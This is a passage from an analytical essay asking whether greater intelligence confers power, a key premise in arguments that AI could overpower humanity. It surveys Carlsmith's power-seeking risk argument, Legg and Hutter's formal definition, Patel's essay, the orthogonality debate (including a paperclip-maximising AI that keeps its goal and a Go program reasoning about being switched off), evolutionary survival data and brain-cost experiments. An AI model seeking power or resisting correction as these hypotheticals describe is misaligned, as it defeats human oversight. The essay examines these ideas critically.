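# Intelligence and practical prowess: whether the ability to process information is the ability to succeed in the world

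## The argument and its two meanings of intelligence

Intelligence, in the everyday sense, is the cluster of mental abilities that lets a person or an animal learn, reason, predict and plan. Psychologists test for it, biologists compare it across species, and computer scientists have tried since the mid-twentieth century to produce it in machines, as artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and philosophers expect AI systems to become far more intelligent than humans, and fear that such systems could then take control of the world or wipe out humanity. Part of that fear rests on the claim that a being that thinks far better than its rivals will get its way against them. Critics answer that rocks and sponges outlast thinking beings, that the most intelligent people do not have the most children, and that finding a solution falls far short of carrying it out.

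In its barest form the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will come to exceed human beings in cognitive ability, that is, in how well they process information: learning, reasoning, predicting and planning.
2. Greater cognitive ability gives greater power.
3. Therefore AI systems will be able to overpower human beings.

Critics of this kind mostly grant the claim about cognitive ability, at least for argument's sake, and attack the claim that greater cognitive ability gives greater power (the power premise). People who argue about AI risk in public rely on this premise fairly often. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning on both sides, labels one recurring argument "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable" and records six versions of it from four speakers. The argument is that AI passes the human level, that a vastly more intelligent entity can model,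 predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and that humans therefore cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest it. The second step is the power premise with an added explanation of how intelligence gives power.

Philosophers sometimes spend little time on this argument. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) simply claims that a sufficiently intelligent system would plausibly be more powerful than humanity and able to dominate it "if it wanted to". The paper cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in support, then assumes the capacity for domination and turns to what such a system would want. Answering that question requires separate premises about goals, because the three-step argument concerns only what AI systems could do.

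### Carlsmith's version

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, states the argument much more carefully in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He starts from the view that "intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force" for controlling and transforming the world, where agency means, loosely, pursuing objectives with the help of a model of the world. His evidence is that no other species has made anything like Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider or the Bingham Canyon Mine. Something about human minds, working within an inherited culture and technology, seems central to the explanation.

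In a footnote, Carlsmith says that by "more intelligent than humans" he means better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering and so on, not "optimization power" or "achieving objectives". His step from intelligence to power is therefore a claim about the world that could be false, and he treats it as one. Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He also grants that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology. One way his picture might mislead, he says, is that it is unclear how to divide the credit among intelligence, culture, technology and trade.

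Carlsmith's formal argument has six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with certain capabilities; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do; (4) some systems in use will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways; (5) this will scale up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all six are true at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% in May 2022.

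Carlsmith requires the systems in question to outperform the best humans at tasks which, at an advanced level, bring significant power in today's world. He names scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy, but does not list intelligence itself. This replaces the broad claim that intelligence as such brings power with a claim about particular tasks, which people can check one at a time. The drawback, which Carlsmith admits, is that the tasks that bring power can change as society and technology change. A system could also be the best at one of these tasks and still be far from able to overpower everyone. Carlsmith says that some systems over his threshold might not be very threatening even in aggregate, and he relies on the premise about scaling up to cover the remaining gap.

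Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, such as money, allies, computing capacity and legal authority. An agent with more of these also has more power in a sense that is easier to apply case by case, namely the range of outcomes it could bring about if it chose to, given its position and resources. Practical prowess is the ability to bring about the results one intends in the actual world, with the body, resources and opposition one actually has. An heir who takes over a shipping line gains power overnight, because he can now order ten ships or close an office in Rotterdam. Whether the company does what he hopes, against competitors who know the trade, depends on his prowess. A harbour pilot may have a great deal of prowess but very little power. For the AI-risk inference to hold, good thinking has to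 make a system good at getting results, and those results have to add up to a wide range of outcomes it could bring about.

### Intelligence as an average over many worlds

Other writers include success in the definition of intelligence. After reviewing many definitions by psychologists, Legg and Hutter (2007) settled on this one in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Much of the AI literature uses this goal-achievement definition or something close to it. It has precedents in psychology, such as Robert Sternberg's "successful intelligence," a person's skill in attaining whatever he or she wants from life within a given society. A statement by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter also quote, is closer to cognitive ability. It defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning,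 abstract thinking and quick learning.

Legg and Hutter see no conflict between the two meanings. They hold that reasoning and planning are among the causes and intelligence is the effect. That may be good enough for defining a word, but it hides what is at issue in the AI-risk inference, which is how reliably those causes produce that effect.

Their formal version starts from an agent and an environment that exchange signals in turns. The agent sends actions; the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two fifty-cent coins, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. An intelligent player would notice after a while if the coins were biased,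 and change the guess. The score of an agent across all such games is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

and the symbols mean the following.

- π (pi) is the agent's policy, a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
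- V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it on some reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer.
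- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the weighted values, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Legg and Hutter weight the environments unequally because equal weight can't be spread over infinitely many of them, and because they want to reward the use of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Ordinary intelligence tests also reward it. The usual answer to "2, 4, 6, 8, what next?" is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

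Success is part of this definition, and yet a high score does not amount to success. The score averages over all environments, while anyone who succeeds or fails does so in one. Take a toy case with only two environments, one of complexity 1 (weight 0.5) and one of complexity 2 (weight 0.25), and two agents:

| | Reward in world 1 (weight 0.5) | Reward in world 2 (weight 0.25) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
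| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 |

Agent A is more intelligent than agent B, but B collects four times as much reward in world 2. If both agents live in world 2, A's higher intelligence score does not help it.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If they are swapped, so that world 2 counts for 0.5 and world 1 for 0.25, B wins by 0.525 to 0.325, although the agents are the same. Such a swap is possible because an environment's complexity depends on which reference machine is used to measure it. Hibbard (2014) discusses this dependence in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* and mentions as a possible remedy a rule for choosing the machine, such as taking the one with the fewest internal states. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects to the weight given to simple environments, since almost all environments have a complexity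 above 100, yet an agent's performance in those at or below 100 determines nearly all of its score. A world of rival states, courts and weather presumably takes a much longer program to describe, in which case doing well there adds almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter could answer that an agent which copes with every simple environment must learn quickly, and that quick learning carries over to complicated ones. That may be true, but it would have to be established by studying agents, because it does not follow from the formula. Nor does anyone have such scores for people or commercial AI models to compare with their careers, since the measure is "only a theoretical definition" and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

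Legg and Hutter accept that intelligence does not always lead to success. In their example, a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note, and if the player answers "no", the man keeps it. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to answer "yes". Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who answers "yes" in that round. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern may answer "no" and live. On their account, the intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given the available evidence, even though it sometimes fails.

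### Patel on Stalin, physicists and firms

On 16 May 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) criticized the goal-achievement definition of intelligence, which he had used himself, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Someone had asked him what intelligence was, and he had replied that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person then asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel grants that such people are competent and clever, but says that nobody who imagines a superintelligent AI imagines a more extreme Trump. He concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

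Intelligence can also have a narrower meaning, such as skill with abstract concepts and with rotating shapes in the head. Patel objects that the most powerful people do not have the most of this skill; as he puts it, "The physicists are not running the world." He suspects, without giving figures, that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and made it decisive. Outside such games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust that make large numbers of people cooperate with you. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority.

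Patel accepts that AI systems could seek power, since a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But developers currently make AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks ability at such tasks does not correlate strongly with power. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how the nation fares, because a person's intelligence also benefits others. Smarter societies save more, cooperate more and coordinate better. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore thinks a better model of an AI future is automated firms outcompeting everyone else in the normal capitalist way, rather than a single AI outthinking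 the world.

The Stalin example works against the informal definition but less well against the formal one. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent is only the rule that turns experience into actions. What an action achieves depends on the environment, which includes Stalin's party machine, army and secret police. His score would depend on how the same rule would do in every computable world, including the very many in which nobody obeys him, so one successful career is little evidence of a high score. Still, hardly anyone has the formula in mind when they use the definition in conversation, and Patel's questioner was right about that use.

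The replies to the essay are mostly readers' comments, and they offer arguments but no data. One reader beneath Patel's own posting asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, the reader argues, intelligence contributes strongly to power, even though the very top positions also select for charisma, ambition and a taste for risk. The same reader accepts the picture of AI collectives but is not reassured by it, because AI systems can copy themselves, transfer memories and communicate with one another far more easily than with people. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum argues in a longer reply that the person who understands physics is rarely the person who can direct a crowd, so power among humans goes to whoever is best placed to steer the others. An AI, in this reader's view, could in principle have both talents and run as thousands of cooperating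 instances.

The physicists have high ability in one field without matching social skill or ambition, but that last reply is right that a machine need not have the same combination. Patel is right, though, that coding benchmarks can't rule it out. His own remarks about nations are another reason not to read the essay as reassurance. If intelligence does little for an individual and a great deal for a society, then the power premise looks weak for one clever machine and fairly strong for a large population of them. Automated firms that outcompete everyone else would hold a good deal of power.

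### How each side can slip between the meanings

Someone who believes the AI-risk inference can support its opening premise, that AI will surpass humans in intelligence, by pointing to cognitive ability, since AI systems do better every year on examinations in mathematics and programming. They can then support the power premise by defining intelligence as success in achieving goals. But under that definition the power premise is a tautology, and the opening premise becomes the claim that AI will surpass humans at achieving goals in the world, which examination results do not establish. If intelligence instead means cognitive ability, the examination results are relevant to the opening premise, but the power premise is no longer true by definition and needs separate evidence.

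Critics can also switch between the two meanings. They can define intelligence so narrowly that it excludes persuasion, political judgement and a sense of timing, observe that intelligence in this sense does not rule the world, and conclude that there is little to fear from a machine that surpasses people at everything, including persuasion and judgement. Another reader, commenting under Patel's essay, accuses him of treating intelligence as mainly abstract, scientific or technical. The charge is mostly mistaken, because he allows that a machine could have a politician's gifts and doubts only whether present training produces them.

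Using "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability throughout avoids both slips, but it reveals a further difficulty, which is that the power premise can be read as a weaker or a stronger claim. It could mean that cleverer agents tend to have somewhat more power, other things being equal. That may well be true, but it would not establish the conclusion, because other things are not equal. Humans start with the armies, land, money and positions of authority. The conclusion follows only if the advantage in thinking is large enough, and translates well enough into results, to overcome that head start.

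### General and instrumental intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) find a different ambiguity in the case for AI risk. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises. The first, the "singularity claim", is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that the two readings use different senses of "intelligence". The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding good means to a given goal without reflecting on the goal. If they are right, the argument is invalid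 because its key word changes meaning between the premises.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using a single sense of intelligence throughout, but neither sense works. If the machine has general intelligence, it can presumably do what humans do, which is examine their goals and sometimes revise them, on ethical grounds among others. It is then no longer obvious that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. If the machine has only instrumental intelligence, it looks like a chess program that is superhuman at chess but knows nothing else. To become dangerous, the program would have to step outside the game and consider, say, seizing the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. They argue that a machine that could think like the general would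 have no reason to exempt its own goals from this thinking. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and they find this limit arbitrary. They caution that they may have gone wrong somewhere, and that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could still do very significant damage.

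The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He sees no reason to count any part of intelligence as non-instrumental until someone produces a clear example. His test case is an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It can reflect on whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it has to judge the question by its effect on paperclips, and by that standard the switch looks bad. It would give up its goal only in odd strategic situations, for instance if a stronger machine threatened to destroy it and all the paperclips around it unless it switched, and promised a huge number of paperclips if it did. Häggström argues that the Go program, too, can consider any thought that a human can. It rejects "killing all humans has negative utility" because the sentence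 is false if utility means games won, and rejecting false sentences is part of being intelligent.

Häggström accepts that his reasoning mostly fails if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but gives it a probability above zero, so it lowers the risk without removing it. He also concedes that his appeal to fixed final goals is slightly circular, since the possibility of such goals is part of what he is defending. Even so, his argument seems stronger than Müller and Cannon's. They need something close to the claim that an agent able to reflect on a goal will drop it, which does not follow from the ability to reflect.

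But neither side questions the power premise. Müller and Cannon include "out of human control" in the singularity claim because, they argue, more intelligent entities are hard to control, and they say they accept the claim. Häggström holds that enough instrumental intelligence is just what the machine needs to turn the world into paperclips, because "achieving goals is exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at". This treats a definition of intelligence as evidence that the machine would succeed. A machine can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, as the imaginary Go program does, without being able to rob one. The chess program is a more useful case for the question of power because it exists, surpasses every human player, and has no influence over anything beyond the board.

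### Whether the word can bear the weight

Keith Adams, who was at Facebook's AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013, argues for abandoning the vocabulary of intelligence in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (April 2026). He writes that no solid concept in mathematics, information theory or computer science corresponds to intelligence, and that nobody can prove theorems about it, compute bounds on what it can do, or test a system for it. In his view, the terms AGI and ASI (artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence) sound more exact but are just as vague. The meaning of the word has also shifted, since compilers and heuristic search once counted as AI, and people tend to stop calling a process intelligent once they understand it. Adams would rather argue from hardness, a concept from the theory of computation that identifies problems no known method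 can solve efficiently, however clever the solver. He concludes that the strongest worries about AI are at best not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures, such as an international authority with the power to halt research.

Adams's claim about theorems is too strong if taken literally. People have proved theorems about Legg and Hutter's formula, for example that an idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score when it shares the measure's reference machine. Adams writes that attempts to fix a technical meaning have "a history of failure" but does not discuss this one. He is more convincing about usefulness, since nobody can use a measure that changes with the choice of reference machine and cannot directly grade a real system to predict what an AI laboratory's next model could do to the world. But if the word is too vague to support a forecast of catastrophe, the same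 vagueness undermines the reassurance that intelligence does not bring power.

The inference can be made without the word "intelligence". Carlsmith tells readers who dislike the word to substitute "cognitive abilities like planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering, etc" wherever he uses it. The power premise then becomes the claim that agents much better than people at these things would gain power over people. Assessing that claim requires looking at what such abilities have done for the animals, people and machines that have them.

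## Survival without intelligence: rocks, sponges and old lineages

A familiar objection to the power premise is that if thinking gave so much power, things that think would outlast things that don't. Rocks last for billions of years and sponges live for centuries without a brain, whereas humans, the only species that does mathematics, have existed for about 300,000 years and already have weapons that could wipe them out.

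Grouping rocks, sponges and old lineages as examples of survival without intelligence confuses the survival of an object, of a single organism and of a lineage (a line of descent whose members all die). The oldest pieces of rock on Earth are tiny mineral grains. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, cites a 4.1-billion-year-old zircon crystal containing carbon that may have come from early life. Geologists date such grains by measuring how much of their uranium has turned into lead. Zircon lasts because it is hard and reacts with very little.

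Some sponges get very old. In 2012 geochemists estimated that a deep-sea glass sponge, *Monorhaphis chuni*, had lived for about 11,000 years, give or take 3,000. They measured oxygen isotopes and magnesium, which record past sea temperatures, in the long glassy rod that anchors the animal, and worked out from these how long the rod had been growing. Giant barrel sponges on Caribbean reefs may reach 2,300 years, according to a 2008 estimate. Biologists photographed sponges in the Florida Keys over several years, fitted a growth curve and extended it to the largest specimens on record, so the estimate is quite uncertain.

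The horseshoe crab lineage and its body plan have lasted for more than 450 million years, though no individual crab is old. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen, go back somewhere between 2.7 and 3.5 billion years. A lineage survives only by replacing its members, and even "living fossils" have kept evolving, so today's horseshoe crabs differ from the fossilized ones.

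### Klotz's evolutionary argument

In a paper published in August 2026, David Klotz of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart questions the assumption that general intelligence, the flexible human kind, is extraordinarily valuable. People tend to judge species by their technology, culture and control over their surroundings. Intelligence produces these things, so the standard favours it. Klotz proposes a more neutral measure, how long a lineage lasts before it dies out. Biologists can apply it to any species, whatever its brain, and it is basic in that an extinct species achieves nothing further.

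Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and sharks have come through at least four of the five great mass extinctions. Klotz treats those extinctions as natural experiments in which cleverer animals should have survived more often if intelligence protected them. After the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, which killed off about 76% of species, the survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and burrow or live in water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards, as mammals moved into the niches that the dinosaurs had left. Across mass extinctions, the most consistent predictor of a group's survival was how widely it ranged. Klotz finds it telling that palaeontologists do not list brain size among the factors that mattered.

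That omission is weaker evidence than he suggests, because an analysis can't detect the effect of a variable it leaves out. More seriously, no animal alive at the time had anything like human intelligence, so these extinctions can't show whether it helps a species survive. Klotz accepts a version of this objection. He grants that no species has yet been clever enough to foresee an asteroid and deflect it. A species that could might fare differently, but he calls that speculation.

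Klotz's last argument is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. Humans took roughly 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He thinks the danger comes with the ability, because the understanding that produces physics also produces bombs. He expects artificial general intelligence to have the same problem even if its goals are good.

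This is an odd argument to borrow for playing down the power of intelligence, because a species that can wipe itself out, along with much else, is very powerful, though it is not safe. Klotz wants the people who build general AI to bear the burden of showing that the risks are manageable, so he is not offering the horseshoe crab as reassurance either.

He also concedes that persistence is not the only reasonable measure of success, and that 300,000 years is too short a record to settle anything. Humans pass on knowledge much faster through culture than through genes, and might learn to manage their self-made risks that way. Machines may differ from organisms in ways that matter. He also acknowledges survivorship bias, since the old lineages that people can point to are the ones that did not die out.

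### The exchange between Mayr and Sagan

In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996), the two disagreed about whether it was worth searching for radio signals from other civilizations. Sagan, an astronomer, wrote that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, answered that "life on Earth refutes this claim". He argued that if being smart were better, bacteria, protists, fungi and plants should have become smart, but they never did. He added that eyes have evolved independently scores of times, but high intelligence only once, in what he guessed might be 50 billion species. According to the caption of a sponge photograph printed with the debate, sifting food from seawater does not require intelligence, and a sponge forced through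 a fine mesh can reassemble itself from the separate cells.

Mayr offers two explanations for the rarity of high intelligence. Either natural selection does not favour it, or it is extraordinarily hard to acquire, because brains use so much energy and because mothers had to be free to carry helpless infants while the infants' brains grew. If intelligence does little for its owner, that is evidence against the power premise. But if it is very useful and merely hard to reach by small steps, each of which has to be beneficial overall, then we can infer little from its rarity about what it can do once it exists. Mayr leans towards the second explanation, concluding that high intelligence seems to need a rare combination of favourable circumstances.

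Sagan replied that the simple organisms on Mayr's list "are our ancestors", so they did evolve smartness, along with everything else. His reply also weakens Klotz's comparison, because the human line, counted from the first cells, is as old as that of the cyanobacteria. Humans are not obviously short-lived as a species either. Mayr put the average lifetime of a species at about 100,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* has already lasted about three times that. (Mayr thought the species that fossil hunters usually find, which last for millions of years, were exceptional.) The comparison makes horseshoe crabs 1,500 times as old as humans only because it sets a whole group of species against a single one.

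Sagan also argued that any civilization that lasts must learn to track and deflect asteroids. He put the chance of an impact that destroys civilization at about 1 in 2,000 over the next century. Mayr called this argument totally unrealistic, asking how the survivors of earlier impacts could have been selected for skill in electronics. Mayr is right that impacts do not select for technical skill, but Sagan's argument requires only that civilizations without the technology eventually get hit.

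In *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?*, Heinberg (2025) credits Mayr with concluding that high intelligence may be a lethal mutation. In the exchange with Sagan, Mayr makes the more modest claims that high intelligence is rare and that civilizations are short-lived.

### Surviving by being many and by being smart

Even a 1 in 2,000 risk of extinction per century, if it never changed, would leave a civilization with less than a 1% chance of surviving a million years. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asks what anything, from a species to the data on a hard drive, would need to survive for ever.

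Call the hazard in year *n*, written h(n), the probability that something which has survived until then perishes in that year. The probability of surviving the first *n* years is the product

P(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

and the probability of surviving for ever is whatever P(n) approaches as *n* grows. Provided that no single hazard equals 1, this limit is above zero exactly when the sum h(1) + h(2) + h(3) + … is finite. The proof has two halves.

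- If the sum is infinite, survival for ever has probability zero. For any hazard h, the number 1 − h is at most e^(−h). Multiplying these inequalities together shows that P(n) is at most e raised to the power −(h(1) + … + h(n)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit.
- If the sum is finite, there is some year after which all the remaining hazards together add up to less than one half. The chance of perishing in any of those later years cannot exceed their sum, so anything that reaches that year has a better than even chance of lasting for ever. The chance of reaching it is a product of finitely many positive numbers, and is therefore positive too.

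With a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, the sum is infinite and the chance of surviving for ever is exactly zero. The chance falls below one half after about 6,900 years and continues like this:

| Years survived | Probability at a constant yearly hazard of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4 × 10^(−44) |

Now suppose the hazard starts at the same 1 in 10,000 but halves every century. The hazards of the first century add up to 0.01, those of the second to 0.005, and so on, for a total of 0.02 over all time. The chance of lasting for ever is then at least 98%. If the hazard is instead 1 in 10,000 divided by the number of the year, it still shrinks towards zero, but too slowly to leave any chance of lasting for ever, because its sum is infinite.

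The same arithmetic shows how survivorship bias works. If a million lineages each face a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, about 45 will be left after 100,000 years. A biologist who studied those 45 might look for what helped them survive, although they had no advantage over the rest.

Eubanks describes two ways to reduce the hazards, one of which is to have many copies. Suppose a hard drive has an even chance of failing in any year, and its owner adds a copy in an independent place each year, replacing any that fail. The data then have about a 29% chance of lasting forever, because the risk of losing every copy in the same year halves each year. Life on Earth works roughly like this, with huge numbers of varied organisms in different places. But the method fails if there is any constant chance of losing all the copies at once, for instance to a giant comet.

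The other way to survive is to be smart, which is the only option for a single system with no copies. It has to predict the dangers around it and keep getting better at this, because a constant risk of death eventually kills it. It also has to predict its own behavior, because a system that can rewrite its own rules might drop the one that keeps it alive. Eubanks uses Alan Turing's work on the halting problem to argue that no general procedure can tell whether any given system of this kind will do so. He acknowledges that it may still be possible to check particular designs. He considers having many copies the more robust strategy.

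But humans use both strategies, and so would an AI system that could copy itself. Large numbers also don't protect against a danger that all the copies share. By Eubanks's own condition, horseshoe crabs have no chance of lasting for ever on a planet with a constant risk of a sterilising impact, and they cannot lower that risk. A species with telescopes and rockets might be able to, but it also faces dangers that only such a species creates. Klotz believes that intelligence adds hazards faster than it removes them. He may be right, but the evidence so far comes from one species and less than a century of nuclear weapons.

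### What brains cost and what they buy

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to figures Klotz cites. Biologists have looked for the benefits and drawbacks of brains by breeding animals for larger brains or faster learning, then tracking how long they live.

Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, used guppies from breeding lines whose brains differed by up to 13.8% relative to body size. They stocked six artificial streams with 800 fish each, half from large-brained and half from small-brained lines, let the fish settle for six weeks, and then added one pike cichlid, a natural predator, to each stream. Large-brained females survived 13.5% longer on average. When the experiment ended in week 20, an estimated 50.2% of them were alive, compared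 with 43.6% of the small-brained females. Brain size made no detectable difference to male survival. Large-brained males are also more colourful, and the researchers suspect that being easier to see cancelled out any benefit of a larger brain.

The result reverses without the predator. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept fish from the same breeding programme in individual tanks with plenty of food. The large-brained fish lived for 1,044 days on average, about 18% less than the small-brained fish, which lived for 1,274. (The 22% in the abstract is how much longer the small-brained fish lived.) The researchers suggest that a larger brain takes energy away from maintaining the rest of the body.

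It is less clear how much cleverer these fish are. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no such link among 96 females from the same lines in a test where the rewarded choice kept switching. Critics have also disputed whether an earlier learning test showed better learning at all. The guppy experiments are therefore firmer evidence about brain size than about cognitive ability.

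Researchers have studied the effects of learning ability directly by breeding fruit flies for it. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept populations for 51 generations in conditions designed to favour flies that learned associations well. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reported that improved learning came with a loss of competitive ability. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that populations bred for learning lived 15% shorter on average than unselected ones. It also found that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young, though this gap disappeared with age.

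Faster learning does not always have serious drawbacks. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, bred parasitic wasps for fast learning and found no loss of lifespan or fertility. They inferred a small disadvantage only because the wasps' learning gradually fell back to its old level once the selection stopped. But Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, found that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer after release into the wild, although this correlation cannot show that slow learning saved them.

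Comparisons between species give mixed evidence on whether larger brains aid survival. Studies summarised by Kotrschal and colleagues found that larger-brained birds have lower mortality in the wild and are better at colonising towns. Larger-brained mammals, birds and reptiles, but not fish, are also more likely to establish themselves when people introduce them to a new place. However, Klotz cites a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues which found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean later and bear smaller litters. These findings are compatible if a larger brain helps an animal survive a hard winter, while slow breeding keeps its population from recovering after heavy losses. Humans cause many of those losses today, so the mammal result may partly reflect the harm that a more intelligent species does to slow breeders.

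Together, the experiments suggest that better cognition is an advantage when there are dangers that a better decision can avoid. In a safe tank with regular meals, it has no benefit to offset its drawbacks.

### Outlasting a rival and displacing it

A grain of zircon cannot respond to a threat, and it has no practical prowess because it has no goals. It would also have no intelligence if intelligence is defined as achieving goals, because it takes no actions. Yet if persistence measured success, the grain would rank above every organism that has ever lived. This is a good reason to doubt that persistence measures the kind of success that matters for the AI-risk inference. Sponges and bacteria are better examples because they respond to their surroundings, but they respond in few ways and to few kinds of threat.

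The inference is about what happens when one party wants something and another stands in the way. A boulder may have lain on a hillside since the last ice age because nobody had a use for it, but a quarry company that wants the stone can turn it into gravel in a day. Many of the most impressive survival records come from similarly quiet places, and they reflect the surroundings as much as the survivor. The oldest sponges grow in the deep sea, and Klotz himself describes sulphur-eating microbes that have barely changed in 2.3 billion years because their niche has been so stable.

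Displacing a rival does not require lasting long, either. The AI-risk inference does not cover how long AI systems would survive after winning. If they took control and then destroyed themselves within a century, Klotz's suspicions about intelligence would seem well founded, but the people the systems had overpowered would be no better off.

The examples refute the belief that intelligence is necessary for survival or always improves it. Some lineages have lasted for a very long time without it. Brains and learning have drawbacks that can outweigh their benefits, and they help only when a better decision could change the outcome. Greater cognitive ability therefore does not give greater power in every setting. The examples leave open whether it does so in the settings where people and AI systems would compete, such as markets, laboratories, computer networks and governments.

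An essay on the site The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017, uses an analogy with biology to argue that a true superintelligence is impossible. No organism could be the fittest in every environment, since it would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. By the same reasoning, no single mind could be the best at every problem. A reader replied that such limits do not stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reply seems right, because a mind could overpower people without being the best at everything, as long as it was better than they are at the things that decide the contest.

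## Why the most intelligent people do not have the most children

Biologists more often judge an organism by its reproductive fitness, its expected contribution of offspring to later generations, than by how long its lineage lasts. Critics of the power premise can also argue that intelligence is not success by this measure, because natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving offspring, and the most intelligent people do not have the most children.

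The claim that the most intelligent people do not have the most children is true in some populations and false in others. Using number of children to measure success is a bigger problem for the argument.

### What the data show

Reeve, Heeney and Woodley of Menie (2018), in *A systematic review of the state of literature*, gathered 17 datasets, 12 of them American, that recorded people's scores on cognitive tests and how many children they had. All but one pointed to fewer children at higher scores. The average correlation was −0.11, on a scale where −1 would mean that family size fell in perfect step with rising scores and 0 would mean no such relation. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1% of the variation in family size. It also differed a good deal between groups:

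| Group | Average correlation between test score and number of children |
|---|---|
| All datasets | −0.11 |
| Women | −0.13 |
| Men | −0.06 |
| Samples with an average age below 45 | −0.14 |
| Samples with an average age of 45 or more | −0.07 |
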